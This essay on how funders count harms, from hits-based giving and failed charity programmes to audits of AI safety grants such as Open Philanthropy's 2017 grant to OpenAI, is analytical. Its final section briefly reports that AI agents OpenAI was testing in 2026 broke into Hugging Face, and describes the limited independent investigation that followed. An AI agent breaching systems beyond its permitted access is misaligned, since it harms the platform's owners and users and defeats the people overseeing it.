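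The vaccination forecast was wrong by a factor of nearly two and the vitamin forecast by a factor of about five. When forecasts are that far off, a harm worth 4 per cent of a programme's value can hardly affect which charities to fund. But a funder that backs untested ideas risks harms several times larger than the programme's benefits, and those would matter a great deal.

### Hits-based giving

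GiveWell is best known for programmes backed by trials. *Hits-based giving* (Karnofsky, 2016) defends a different approach, funding many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few succeed greatly. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, wrote it as a leader of the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving. He was willing to support work with a more than 90 per cent chance of failing if the possible success was big enough. One of his examples was the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, which greatly increased harvests in Asia and Latin America.

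In his essay on Open Philanthropy's website, Karnofsky argued that philanthropists are well placed to make such bets because they can back work that takes deep knowledge to appreciate and would be hard to justify to a wide audience. This is the freedom from voters and customers that Reich described. Because such work takes deep knowledge to judge, few outsiders will be able to tell when it is doing damage.

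Karnofsky compared this approach to venture capital, in which investors buy shares in young companies, most of which fail. Suppose an investor puts 1 million dollars into each of ten companies. Nine go bankrupt and the tenth becomes worth 30 million, so the investor has tripled the money. In a talk transcribed by Open Philanthropy (2017), Karnofsky imagined ten philanthropic bets of which nine "fail miserably and even comically" and one goes so well that the ten together are a good return. In another talk, also transcribed by Open Philanthropy (2017), he said he was fine with "failing to have any impact" in most cases.

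In both talks, the worst result he mentioned was that the money achieved nothing. That correctly describes an investor's worst case, because company law limits a shareholder's loss to the stake. If the company poisons a river, the people downstream bear that loss, and it never appears in the investor's returns. A philanthropist's returns are the effects on other people, so they include harms like the poisoned river and can fall far below zero.

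The essay advises considering how much damage a project could do if its ideas were wrong, as a guide to how much caution it needs. But the venture capital analogy gives a funder no way to count that damage against the portfolio's benefits.

### One harmful grant in a hundred

The omission can reverse the verdict on a whole portfolio. Suppose a foundation makes 100 grants of 1 million dollars each, with these results:

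| Grants | Result of each grant | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Nothing | 0 |
| 15 | $3m of benefit | +$45m |
| 4 | $20m of benefit | +$80m |
| 1 | $90m of harm | −$90m |
| All 100 | Cost of $1m | −$100m |

If the foundation leaves out the harm, it has spent 100 million dollars to produce 125 million in benefits, a net gain of 25 million. If it counts the harm, it has a net loss of 65 million, because the harm from one grant cancelled the benefits of all four hits and three of the smaller successes.

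People outside the foundation still gained 35 million dollars more than they lost. They would have gained more if the foundation had given them its 100 million. So on these figures the portfolio did no net harm but was a bad use of money.

The foundation can also calculate how much risk it can take. The average grant gains 0.25 million dollars after costs, before subtracting any harm. To at least break even, the portfolio must keep the chance of serious harm per grant, multiplied by the size of that harm, at or below this amount. If one grant in 100 does serious harm, the harm can be no larger than 25 million dollars. If the harm is 90 million dollars, it can happen in no more than about one grant in 360.

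### Harms too rare to show up

A foundation can't confirm from its own experience that its grants are that safe. If each grant has a 1 per cent chance of serious harm, independently of the others, the chance that 100 grants produce none is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37 per cent. Using the same benefits and the same harm of 90 million dollars, 100 grants could turn out as follows:

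| Grants that do serious harm | Chance | Result after costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | Gain of $25m |
| One | 37% | Loss of $65m |
| Two or more | 26% | Loss of at least $155m |

If many foundations followed this strategy, more than a third of them would see a gain and no disaster. Those foundations would have good reason to think their judgement was sound, even though the strategy loses 65 million dollars on average. They might also be the most likely to expand and advise others.

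By the same calculation as for a trial in which nobody dies, finding no harm in 100 grants rules out only rates of harm above about 3 per cent. To show that serious harm happened in fewer than one grant in 360, the foundation would need to find none in nearly 1,100 grants. Both figures assume that it would notice every harm. If it noticed only half, finding none in 100 grants would rule out only rates above about 6 per cent.

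Grants that rest on the same idea are even less informative. Suppose all 100 pay for prison visits to frighten teenagers out of crime, and there is a 1 per cent chance that such visits do serious harm everywhere they are tried. The average harm is the same as before, but the foundation now has a 99 per cent chance of seeing no serious harm and a 1 per cent chance of seeing it from all 100 grants. Real portfolios lie between fully independent grants and grants that all share the same risk. Funders whose grants share a theory, including many in AI safety, are probably closer to the shared-risk case than the number of their grants suggests.

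Funders can improve on this by pooling their records. If ten foundations with 100 grants each looked for serious harm in the same way and found none, they could together rule out a rate above about 0.3 per cent. Funders can also estimate the worst plausible result of each grant before making it, using a dark logic model and the record of similar programmes. These estimates will be crude, but a funder only needs to separate grants whose worst result is wasted money from the few that could do damage many times their cost, so that it can focus most of its effort on those few.

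### The people who lose

The calculations so far subtract one person's loss from another person's gain. The philosopher John Rawls objected to this in 1971, arguing that utilitarians treat society as if it were a single person. Someone may accept a painful operation for better health later because the same person bears the pain and gets the benefit, but a villager who loses a farm to a reservoir gets nothing from the larger harvests downstream.

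If harms are subtracted from benefits in GiveWell's units, a programme that doubled the consumption of 117 poor people for a year and caused the death of one child would come out one unit ahead. GiveWell doesn't decide on such totals alone, and its malaria programme is nothing like this example.

Defenders of expected value reply that refusing to set harms against benefits also harms people. If a funder withheld the malaria drugs to avoid the risk of causing up to 3 deaths in every 100,000 children, the 213 children whose deaths the drugs prevent would die. The economist John Harsanyi argued more generally in the 1950s that people would choose whatever gave the best result on average if they did not know which member of society they would turn out to be.

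Harsanyi's argument works well for side effects. Before the campaign starts, nobody knows which child will react badly, and every child who takes the drugs is far more likely to be saved than killed, so a well-informed parent would have good reason to accept. The argument works less well for drug resistance, because some of the people it harms will never have been protected by the drugs. *Economic losers*, a review of deworming, raises the similar possibility that when treating children for worms increases their later earnings, some of the gain comes at the expense of other workers. For such people no hidden lottery took place, and Harsanyi's argument implies that they should accept a loss because they might have been somebody else.

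Compensation answers part of the objection. Suppose the one harmful grant in the portfolio had done 20 million dollars of damage instead of 90 million. The portfolio's net benefit after costs would be 5 million dollars, but some people would have lost 20 million. If the foundation paid them that sum, its costs would rise to 120 million and the benefits to everyone else would still be 125 million. The net benefit would still be 5 million and nobody would be worse off, but the foundation would need a budget a fifth larger, because the people who gained won't fund the compensation.

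To compensate the people it harmed, the foundation would have to find them, which is hard when the harm is a drug that stops working ten years later, and no payment makes up for a death. It can still report total gains and total losses separately, rather than netting a gain of 5 million dollars against a loss of 20 million. It can also check whether the same people keep losing. Expected value is easier to defend when gains and losses fall on different people each time than when the same people always lose, as they would if every reservoir were built in one valley.

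## Stopping, correcting and publishing after a bad result

A funder with a bad result can close the programme, change it or carry on, and it can tell the public or keep quiet. Two foundations and a charity that faced this choice published accounts of what they did, and factors other than evidence influenced all three decisions.

### Irvine's after-school programme

In 1999 the James Irvine Foundation, which makes grants in California, launched the largest programme in its history. Communities Organizing Resources to Advance Learning (CORAL) would spend about 60 million dollars over eight years on after-school activities to improve children's results at the worst-performing schools in five cities. In *Midcourse Corrections to a Major Initiative*, Walker (2007) reconstructed what went wrong from the foundation's internal papers and interviews with its staff and board. Walker had been president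 of Public/Private Ventures, the organisation Irvine hired to repair the programme, so he was not a neutral observer.

In 1998 staff told the board that nobody needed to show that such programmes improved school results, because research already supported them. The evidence consisted of correlations, advocacy and inspiring stories. A first attempt in Pasadena went slowly and caused arguments, so staff decided to give the other cities more planning time and help.

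In May 2003 the programme's evaluators gave most of the activities low ratings. Apart from help with homework, the children were mostly doing art, music and sport. Far fewer had enrolled than planned, and each place cost more than twice what public funders would pay. Newer studies suggested that even a well-run programme of this kind would do little to improve school results. By the programme's midpoint, Irvine had spent more than 30 million dollars on it.

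In January 2004 the Irvine foundation chose Public/Private Ventures to review the programme. On the reviewers' advice, it cut most of the community organising and concentrated on teaching reading and writing to third- and fourth-graders who had fallen behind. The board agreed to this but refused to extend the programme. Four of the five cities completed the change, and the reviewers' staff time for it cost about $500,000 a year. Interim results linked better teaching to faster progress in reading, but this finding did not come from a comparison with similar children outside the programme.

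Walker doubts that the bad results alone would have forced the change. A stock market slump had cut Irvine's assets by a fifth, and the foundation had new leaders and new board members. Some original board members had worried about the plan, but one trustee told Walker that politeness had kept them from pressing their questions.

Irvine published Walker's account in May 2007, four years after the low ratings. Candid's *Public Crisis and Internal Struggle* dates the ratings to May 2004, but Irvine had already hired its reviewers by then. Irvine had faced press criticism over a former president's pay. James Canales, its chief executive, told Candid that the criticism had made the foundation want to be more open about its decisions.

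### Hewlett's three neighbourhoods

The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation began its Neighborhood Improvement Initiative in 1996. Over ten years it spent more than 20 million dollars on reducing poverty and developing local leaders in East Palo Alto, West Oakland and the Mayfair area of San Jose. Three community foundations, charities that manage donations for a local area, ran the work. Hewlett then commissioned Prudence Brown and Leila Fiester to find out why the results were so modest, and published their report, "Hard Lessons about Philanthropy and Community Change", in 2007.

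Brown and Fiester interviewed about two dozen people, whose accounts the Hewlett Foundation described as conflicting but equally plausible. Some neighbourhood groups felt that the foundations had broken a promise to let residents find their own solutions. Some staff at the community foundations thought Hewlett treated them as grantees instead of partners. The planners had set six goals, including producing statistical evidence that poverty had fallen, but had not explained how the goals connected.

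Nobody could judge progress towards that goal in time to change the programme. Paul Brest, Hewlett's president, and Canales explained why in *Let's Stop Reinventing Potholes* (2007), an opinion article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy. From the start, Hewlett had paid for studies of how the work was going, but it added ways to measure results only towards the end.

Hewlett's public statements are also inconsistent. In a press release, the foundation claimed that the initiative had improved life in all three neighbourhoods. In the article, Brest and Canales claimed this only for Mayfair and East Palo Alto, and wrote that the West Oakland project had "imploded". They blamed mistrust of outsiders and feuds among local leaders. Neither text compares the neighbourhoods with similar ones, so readers cannot tell whether the money left West Oakland unchanged or made its divisions worse.

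### No Lean Season

In northern Bangladesh, farm labourers run short of work and food in the weeks before the main harvest. The charity Evidence Action ran a programme called No Lean Season, which offered poor households an interest-free loan of about 20 dollars so that someone could travel to find work. *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023) reports that in trials in 2008 and 2014, such offers raised the share of households that sent someone away by 25 to 40 percentage points.

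Evidence Action raised 11 million dollars to expand the programme, according to WJCT (2019), a public radio station. It offered loans to 158,155 households in 2017, up from 16,268 the year before. GiveWell named it a top charity in November 2017, while a trial of the expanded version was still running.

In this trial, researchers randomly chose which branches of a local lender would offer the loans. They compared migration from villages with loans to migration from villages in the areas of branches that offered none. *No Lean Season 2017 summary of results* (Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues, 2018) estimates that the loans raised migration by 0.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 8. That rules out an effect anywhere near the earlier 25 to 40 points.

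Mitchell and colleagues think the lender's staff offered loans mainly to people who would have travelled anyway. The lender judged staff by how many loans they made, and people who already planned to travel were the easiest to sign up. When the programme ran again in 2018, it increased migration by 12 percentage points in the original districts and not at all in the new ones.

The 2017 results also showed a possible harm. In villages close to those with loans, households seemed 4 to 7 percentage points less likely to send someone away than households in areas without the programme. If the loans had caused this, neighbours would have lost income. The evidence was inconsistent, and in their later analysis Mitchell and colleagues found a small effect in the opposite direction.

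Evidence Action had begun discussing the results with GiveWell by July 2018. In its *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status*, GiveWell halved its estimate of how many people the loans induced to travel and withdrew its recommendation. Evidence Action stopped raising money that November but kept the programme running for a second large trial because it suspected poor delivery was to blame.

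In February 2019 Evidence Action heard an allegation that its local partner had tried to bribe the government agency that approved the programme. It ended the partnership and hired legal and audit firms to investigate. The firms read thousands of emails and documents but could not corroborate the allegation, partly because the partner cooperated little and Evidence Action's own staff contradicted one another. They found that an employee had paid about 400 dollars, supposedly to a consultant, without following the charity's rules. Evidence Action announced the closure that June in *We're Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program*, explaining that finding a new partner and rebuilding the programme would take up to two years and that its other projects were a better use of the time.

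The same statement disclosed that five people from households in the programme had died in January 2019, when an overloaded truck fell onto a shelter where workers at a brick kiln were sleeping. The accident killed 13 people in all. Four of the five were boys aged 15 to 17, although the rules required every traveller to be at least 18. An independent investigator judged the safeguards robust but found that they could not stop an adult from passing the money to a teenager.

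Evidence Action then asked whether the loans had led more under-18s to travel than would have gone otherwise. It checked data from the 2014, 2017 and 2018 trials and reported no evidence of an increase. This was the right comparison, because poor families in the region send teenage sons away even without a loan. But it published the conclusion without the figures, so readers can't tell how large an increase the trials could have missed.

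| Programme | First results showing a problem | What the funder or charity did | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | May 2003 | Redesigned it after a review begun in 2004 | May 2007 |
| Neighborhood Improvement Initiative | Measured results only near the end | Let it run for ten years | 2007 |
| No Lean Season | By July 2018 | Stopped fundraising in November 2018, closed it in June 2019 | Late 2018 |

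Evidence Action moved fastest, probably because it had already paid for a trial that measured the outcome it cared about, and because GiveWell was waiting for the results. It has since become less open. *Exited Programs*, a later Evidence Action summary, mentions only "an issue" with the organization's partner and leaves out the deaths.

### Looking for a foundation that admits harm

Irvine and Hewlett both described money that achieved less than they had hoped, but neither reported a harmful outcome. Other foundations' admissions are similar. The Edna McConnell Clark Foundation funded a programme in four American cities that asked neighbourhoods to help protect children from abuse. According to Youth Today's *Lessons from a Letdown*, the foundation's former president helped write a four-page statement to accompany the nearly 300-page evaluation. He conceded that the programme had not made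 children safer, since reports of abuse showed no consistent change.

Even this much candour is unusual. In *Foundations Fail at Failing*, the communications consultant Michael Remaley describes searching the websites of 21 foundations that supported better evaluation for terms such as "mistake" and "unmet goal". Most had posted only a few evaluations, many of them flattering. He found the fullest and frankest reports at Irvine. This was one person's informal search, and foundations may describe failures in words he did not try.

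The Northwest Area Foundation, which funds work against poverty in the north-western United States, came closest to admitting harm. Its Community Ventures programme set up new local organisations instead of funding existing ones. Cohen (2011), in *Foundations Embrace Failure*, reports that the programme overrode the ways local people governed their communities, and one person Cohen interviewed called the programme a "$100 million mistake". Residents protested, and the foundation took steps to compensate them.

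The foundation published its own review, returned to funding existing groups and began to consider risk in every funding decision. Cohen describes disrupted organisations and dashed hopes but gives no estimate of how many people ended up poorer or otherwise worse off.

### Eugenics and population control

Foundations have also supported work that did far greater harm, which historians and journalists documented much more than the funders did. The Carnegie Institution of Washington, which Andrew Carnegie endowed to fund scientific research, ran the Eugenics Record Office on Long Island from 1918 to 1939. The historian Garland Allen used the office's papers to show how its staff collected family histories and presented poverty and "feeblemindedness" as inherited defects.

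Harry Laughlin, who managed the office, drafted a model law for compulsory sterilisation. Virginia based its 1924 law on it and chose Carrie Buck, a young woman, as the test case. Laughlin gave written evidence that her supposed defects were hereditary, without having met her, and in 1927 the Supreme Court upheld the law. Paul Lombardo, a legal historian, later found that Buck's daughter, whom the state's witnesses had called abnormal, had made her school's honour roll. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under laws of this kind.

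Carnegie's money did not cause all of those operations. Indiana had passed a sterilisation law in 1907, before the office opened, and other states would probably have followed without Laughlin. But his model made such laws easier to write and defend, and the Nazi government drew on it for its 1933 law. In 1935 scientists who reviewed the office for Carnegie found its records useless for studying human genetics and advised the office to stop campaigning. Carnegie kept the office open for four more years.

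The Rockefeller Foundation had funded German research institutes, including one led by the psychiatrist Ernst Rüdin, who helped write the official commentary on the Nazi law. The historian Stefan Kühl traced these connections in the 1990s. About eighty years after Carnegie closed the office, its president apologised and acknowledged the institution's complicity. In 2021 the Rockefeller Foundation's president said it was still coming to terms with its own part in eugenics.

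Responsibility for population control is harder to apportion. Matthew Connelly's history *Fatal Misconception* (2008) draws on the archives of the organisations involved. From the 1950s the Ford Foundation and the Population Council, founded by John D. Rockefeller 3rd, paid for research into birth control and advised governments on reducing births. Connelly recounts that a doctor at a conference the Council organised in 1962 suggested that individual patients might be expendable if an infection from a contraceptive device left them sterile but alive. In the mid-1960s Indian clinics fitted the devices in large numbers and gave little care to women who bled or fell ill afterwards.

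During India's state of emergency from 1975 to 1977, officials used threats, quotas and sometimes police raids to get people sterilised. Doctors performed more than 8 million operations in one year, and an official inquiry later recorded 1,774 deaths. The Indian government ran the campaign, and it had adopted a family planning policy in 1952, before most of the foreign money arrived. Connelly argues that the foundations helped build a system that measured success by births prevented and made coercion seem reasonable. The argument is persuasive about their influence, but it can't show how many of the operations would have happened without them. Family planning programmes also gave many women contraception they wanted.

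In 1974 Rockefeller called for a reappraisal of population policy that would pay more attention to development and to women. Ford later turned to reproductive health. Neither change of strategy included a count of the people earlier programmes had hurt. The programmes' own statistics would not have helped, because they recorded every forced operation as progress towards a target.

### Why Scared Straight survived

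A harmful programme can also continue after researchers have exposed the harm, as the Scared Straight prison visits did after trials had shown that they increased offending. In 2003 Illinois passed a law requiring Chicago's schools to arrange prison tours for pupils at risk of crime. In 2011 an American cable channel launched a series about Scared Straight, and two senior Justice Department officials responded with a newspaper article warning that the visits could do harm.

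A swaggering boy meets a murderer, cries, and promises to change. The story is easy to believe, and it makes better television than a table of reoffending rates. The 1978 documentary *Scared Straight!* won an Oscar and reported that 16 of its 17 teenagers had stayed out of trouble for three months. Without a comparison group, that figure means little, since most teenagers go three months without an arrest.

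The people involved are also often pleased. Parents see their child come home chastened, and prisoners serving life sentences can feel useful. As with the Cambridge-Somerville counselling, their satisfaction does not show what effect the programme had. The child-protection programme had the same mismatch between satisfaction and effect, although it did not try to frighten anyone. More than nine in ten of its staff thought its work with individual families dealt effectively with children's safety, and most of those families reported modest improvements.

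Staff also have jobs and reputations to protect. Walker writes that Irvine employees who worked mainly on CORAL had careers tied to its survival and came to identify with their grantees. They also controlled its evaluation, and when problems appeared, they asked for more time, money and advice. He thinks grantees tend to do the same, because change means unfamiliar work and perhaps less funding. Staff who run prison visits presumably feel similar pressure, and they would find it harder to admit harm than waste, because they would have to accept that they had hurt children they meant to help.

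Irvine's board could order a change because it paid for all five sites, but no single funder controls Scared Straight. A prison can run a visit with volunteers and a bus, so there may be no large grant to cancel. A sheriff in one state also doesn't have to stop because of a trial in another.

### The Nonprofit Marketplace dispute

Hewlett was open about its neighbourhood programme, but that does not show that it would always be frank about why it closed a programme. In 2006 it had started the Nonprofit Marketplace Initiative, which aimed to persuade 10 per cent of individual donors to rely more on evidence when they gave. It ended the initiative in early 2014, after spending 12 million dollars.

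William Schambra, a critic of this approach to giving, challenged Hewlett's explanation in *Hewlett Foundation Should Be More Open About Shuttered Program* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2014). Hewlett had relied partly on the "Money for Good" study, which found that only 3 per cent of donors gave based on charities' relative performance. But the study appeared in 2010, and a year later Hewlett began funding a new effort to put results into charity ratings. Schambra attributes the closure to a change of president. Larry Kramer, who had other interests, had replaced Brest in 2012. Hewlett's other evidence was an outside evaluation, which it had heavily redacted before publication.

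Schambra quotes Kramer as replying that evaluations showed the programme would miss its goal, so the foundation had followed its own advice and stopped it. Brest, who had championed the programme, also conceded that it had made no measurable difference, and thought it had been ahead of its time.

Schambra is right that the 2010 study cannot by itself explain a decision made in 2014. But he offers no direct evidence of Kramer's motives, and the study and the change of president could both have contributed. A new president has less reason to defend a predecessor's favourite programme and may judge the same evidence more harshly, as Irvine's new leaders seem to have done. The redactions may have protected grantees who had spoken in confidence. Hewlett could have avoided much of the argument by announcing in advance what result would make it stop, and by saying how much the change of president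 affected the decision.

### What to put in a public report

If a foundation learns that the driving lessons it funded increased crashes, its report should open with the number of crashes in each group and the range of effects consistent with the data. The foundation should then list any serious adverse events and say which people it did not follow up, such as other road users.

The report should also state when staff first saw a warning, who heard about it, and how much money the foundation spent before acting. These details are embarrassing, but other funders can learn more from them than from general advice about listening to communities. The report should name whoever made the decision and anything else that influenced it, such as a smaller budget, a new president or a quarrel with a partner.

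The foundation should publish the full evaluation alongside its own response, and explain anything it removes. If the author worked on the programme, the report should disclose that, as Irvine's did. The report should also include the views of pupils and families, who may disagree with both the foundation and the evaluator. It should explain what the foundation will do for those injured.

The foundation should keep the original report online, even if it later writes a shorter and more favourable summary. It should also send the report to every school and charity it can find that runs a similar course, since closing its own programme does not help pupils taking the same lessons elsewhere.

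## What an audit of AI safety grants could adopt

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory and now the company behind ChatGPT. The grant was meant to make advanced AI safer, but critics accuse it of speeding up AI development. Nine years later, critics and defenders still disagree about what the money did. Better records would have narrowed the dispute, and funders could start keeping them for the grants they make now.

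### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy paid OpenAI 10 million dollars a year for three years. Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, was to oversee its safety and governance work. *OpenAI General Support* (2017), the funder's explanation of the grant, gives this partnership as the main reason for it. Staff thought that OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, best combined top researchers with an explicit aim of building world-changing AI. They wanted a voice in such an organisation before the technology arrived.

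Critics argue that OpenAI sped up the whole field, leaving less time to make AI safe, and that the $30 million grant was a large part of its early money. OpenAI announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015 but later said it had received about $130 million in donations in total. The grant equals nearly a quarter of that. The funder's backing may also have encouraged safety-minded researchers to work there, and some of them helped build its models.

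The influence that came with the grant also proved fragile. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded a rival company, Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the board that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within a week, and Toner lost her seat.

The main defence is that OpenAI would have found the money anyway. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, reviewed messages from 2016 and discussed the decision with Karnofsky. He thinks that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so raised funds and set up its for-profit company before 2019. Alternatively, its other early donors might have given more. If he is right about the fundraising, the grant may have slowed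 OpenAI's turn to commercial investors.

Karnofsky was more guarded when Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He accepted that faster AI progress is bad, all else being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he credited OpenAI with setting some good precedents, and guessed that another company in its place would have cared less about the risks. He disagreed that the grant was net negative, but added, "but I don't know".

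### Evidence that would have helped

Much of the dispute depends on what other donors would have done. Suppose every million dollars of research gives a laboratory a 1 per cent chance of a breakthrough that attracts large investors. With 100 million dollars from other donors, the laboratory has a 63 per cent chance of at least one breakthrough, and a grant of 30 million raises that to 73 per cent. If other donors would have supplied the 30 million anyway, the grant adds nothing. If the laboratory would have turned to investors two years earlier without the grant and raised far more, the grant made an early breakthrough less likely.

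These percentages are invented, but documents could show which case was closest to the truth. An auditor would want to know what other donors had offered by early 2017, what OpenAI planned to spend with and without the grant, and which board decisions Karnofsky changed. Moskovitz evidently had some of this evidence when he looked back on the grant. He does not appear to have published it, so outsiders have only the donor's account of the grant.

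Documents can settle only the first steps, such as how much extra money OpenAI had and what that money paid for. The later steps run from OpenAI's models to its rivals' decisions, and from there to the date at which AI becomes dangerous. An auditor would have to rely on judgement for those, and should tell readers which steps rest on it.

### Practices that transfer with little change

Naming harms in advance is the easiest practice to copy. A funder can draw up a dark logic model for AI research as readily as for school lunches, though the harms will be different:

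- **Training.** A course for safety researchers could end up supplying staff to teams that build more capable models.
- **Testing.** In 2025 Open Philanthropy gave Epoch AI, a research group, 70,000 dollars to improve FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing AI. Such tests tell the public how capable models are, but they also give developers a target.
- **Politics.** Anton Leicht, in *The Flood*, warns that if AI safety money flows into American politics too narrowly and visibly, it could provoke opponents and put candidates off the subject. A funder could count the candidates who stop talking about AI.

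Independent evaluation also transfers, but evaluators are harder to find, because the field is small and a few funders pay for much of it.

Publishing bad results requires willingness but no new method. Open Philanthropy has admitted doubts about a grantee before. When it gave 3.75 million dollars in 2017 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, it repeated that it had made an earlier grant "despite strong reservations about their research agenda". Other grants get much less explanation. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum operating expenses* explains more than a million dollars in funding in two sentences and does not discuss risks.

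A funder can also count harmful outcomes, provided it reports how many grants it examined. It could review its largest grants plus 30 others chosen at random, and classify each as harmful, not harmful or impossible to tell. If none of the 30 turned out harmful, the true rate among the smaller grants could still be as high as 10 per cent.

### One history and no untreated world

Audits of AI safety grants mostly cannot use controlled trials, because nobody can rerun the years since 2017 without the OpenAI grant. Even the disputed research on food aid and war could compare 125 countries over 36 years, whereas the AI race is a single event. Money, computing power and the number of researchers all rose together during it, so almost any grant made at the start would appear to have caused it.

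Trials remain possible for programmes that serve many people separately. Suppose a training course for AI safety researchers has 200 applicants of similar quality for its last 100 places and fills them by lottery. Three years later, evaluators could compare the share of each group that had worked on making models more capable. If the course raised that share from 10 to 20 per cent, the trial would detect the increase only about half the time, so several courses would need to pool their results. Even the pooled results could not show whether the extra researchers made dangerous AI arrive sooner.

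For a single large grant, recorded forecasts are the best substitute. In 2017 Open Philanthropy could have asked several people outside the organisation how likely OpenAI was to raise the same sum elsewhere within a year. Such forecasts are opinions, but nobody can adjust them later to fit what happened.

### Complaints from the general public

A villager can show the World Bank's complaint office a field that a Bank project flooded. But if a grant brought dangerous AI forward by a few months, it would put almost everyone at slightly greater risk, and nobody could point to a particular injury. An office that accepted complaints from anyone at risk would therefore have to accept them from almost everyone, including people with general objections to AI.

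An audit could accept complaints from people who were not harmed themselves, provided they identify a grant, explain how it does harm and give some evidence. Employees of the grantee would probably send the most useful complaints, if they were free to speak. For several years OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it, and dropped the practice in 2024 after journalists exposed it. A funder can write into its grant agreements that current and former staff may talk in confidence to its reviewer.

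Members of the public could also help decide which risks are worth taking. A funder could invite a few dozen people, chosen by lot, to question its staff about its largest grants, and could publish the staff's answers. Compensation for harm has no obvious equivalent in AI safety, since no funder could pay everyone affected. But a funder could withdraw its endorsement or pay for safety work intended to offset the damage.

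### A harm record for the OpenAI grant

A harm record would have listed the suspected harms before the grant was paid. The draft below uses only concerns that staff could have raised in March 2017.

| How the grant could do harm | Signs to watch | What to compare them with | What would count against the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI uses the money to make AI more capable, sooner | Its spending on safety and on capabilities | What other donors had offered by March 2017 | Others would not have replaced the money, and most of it went on capabilities |
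| The funder's backing draws people into capabilities work | Why new staff joined and what they work on | The other jobs they were considering | Many joined because of the grant, and few work on safety |
| OpenAI's results make rivals hurry | Rivals' budgets and release dates after each major result | Rivals' plans beforehand | Rivals bring releases forward or shorten safety tests |
| The board seat reassures people but changes nothing | A dated list of decisions that Karnofsky changed | What OpenAI's managers first proposed | The list is empty after three years, or the seat lapses |
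| OpenAI publishes research that others misuse | Its publication rules and reports of misuse | How soon others would have published the same work | Misuse follows from work that nobody else was close to publishing |

The record would also name a reviewer with no ties to OpenAI or the funder, who could read OpenAI's budget and the relevant board papers in confidence. Reviews would take place in March 2018, 2019 and 2020. Another would follow after ten years, in March 2027, because some of the harm would take years to appear. Certain events would trigger an extra review, such as OpenAI changing its legal form, taking money from a large investor or losing Karnofsky from its board, all of which happened between 2019 and 2021.

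Open Philanthropy's 2017 page already contains several of these entries.

| Entry | What the funder published in 2017 |
|---|---|
| Purpose | A partnership that would give it influence over safety and governance |
| Possible harms | Doubts about OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly, but nothing in the main text about acceleration |
| Signs to watch | Whether the partnership changed anything, whether OpenAI was still a leading laboratory, and whether the two agreed about risk |
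| Comparison | None, though it noted that OpenAI had other significant sources of money |
| Reviewer | Nobody from outside; OpenAI staff read the page before publication |
| Review dates | Informal reviews each year and a deeper one after three years |
| What would count against the grant | No list, but renewal would depend on whether OpenAI seemed a force for reducing risk, or was becoming one with the funder's help |
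| Conflicts of interest | Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised the funder and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister |

This document is frank by the standards of the foundations that Remaley searched, especially about personal ties. The missing entry on acceleration matters most, because it changes how to read another entry. Staff planned to ask whether OpenAI was still among the groups most likely to make progress towards transformative AI. A yes would have suggested that they had backed the right laboratory, but it would also have given anyone worried about acceleration a reason to investigate whether the grant had helped OpenAI reach that position.

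Open Philanthropy's staff may well have discussed acceleration in private. They wrote that explaining their full thinking about the size of the grant would be "prohibitively difficult", but most of that difficulty would not have applied to an unpublished record. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published any of the planned reviews. It also does not seem to have made OpenAI another grant, but that proves little, since OpenAI had found commercial investors by then.

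### Who could review the grants

A recent investigation of OpenAI shows how reviewers can be independent in one respect and constrained in another. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, and two researchers from METR, which tests what AI systems can do, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Redwood received about $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) in November 2025.

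That grant probably made Redwood more independent of OpenAI. Moskovitz, his wife Cari Tuna and their foundation own no stake in OpenAI, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*, and the investigators took no payment from the company. Limited access constrained the investigators more than their funding did. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agreement with OpenAI excluded the strength of its safeguards, the extent of the break-in and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. A commenter on the LessWrong copy blamed OpenAI for these terms and wanted the kind of access that American air-crash investigators get.

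Redwood would have a financial conflict of interest if it reviewed grants by Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy, and so would many other likely reviewers. The funder's 2025 grants include $4.1 million for Epoch AI, $3 million for the Centre for the Governance of AI, and millions more for groups at Oxford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, used to work for the funder. Journalists have ties too. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* discloses that Coefficient is the publication's main funder.

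New donors will reduce the field's dependence on Coefficient, but many will have made their money from AI companies. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after a share sale that valued it at about 1.5 trillion dollars, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Its seven co-founders have pledged 80 per cent of their shares to charity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts their combined stake at roughly 150 billion dollars at the offer price, which would make the pledge worth about 120 billion.

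Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Before the listing, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if both Anthropic and OpenAI listed. OpenAI may not list until 2027 or later.

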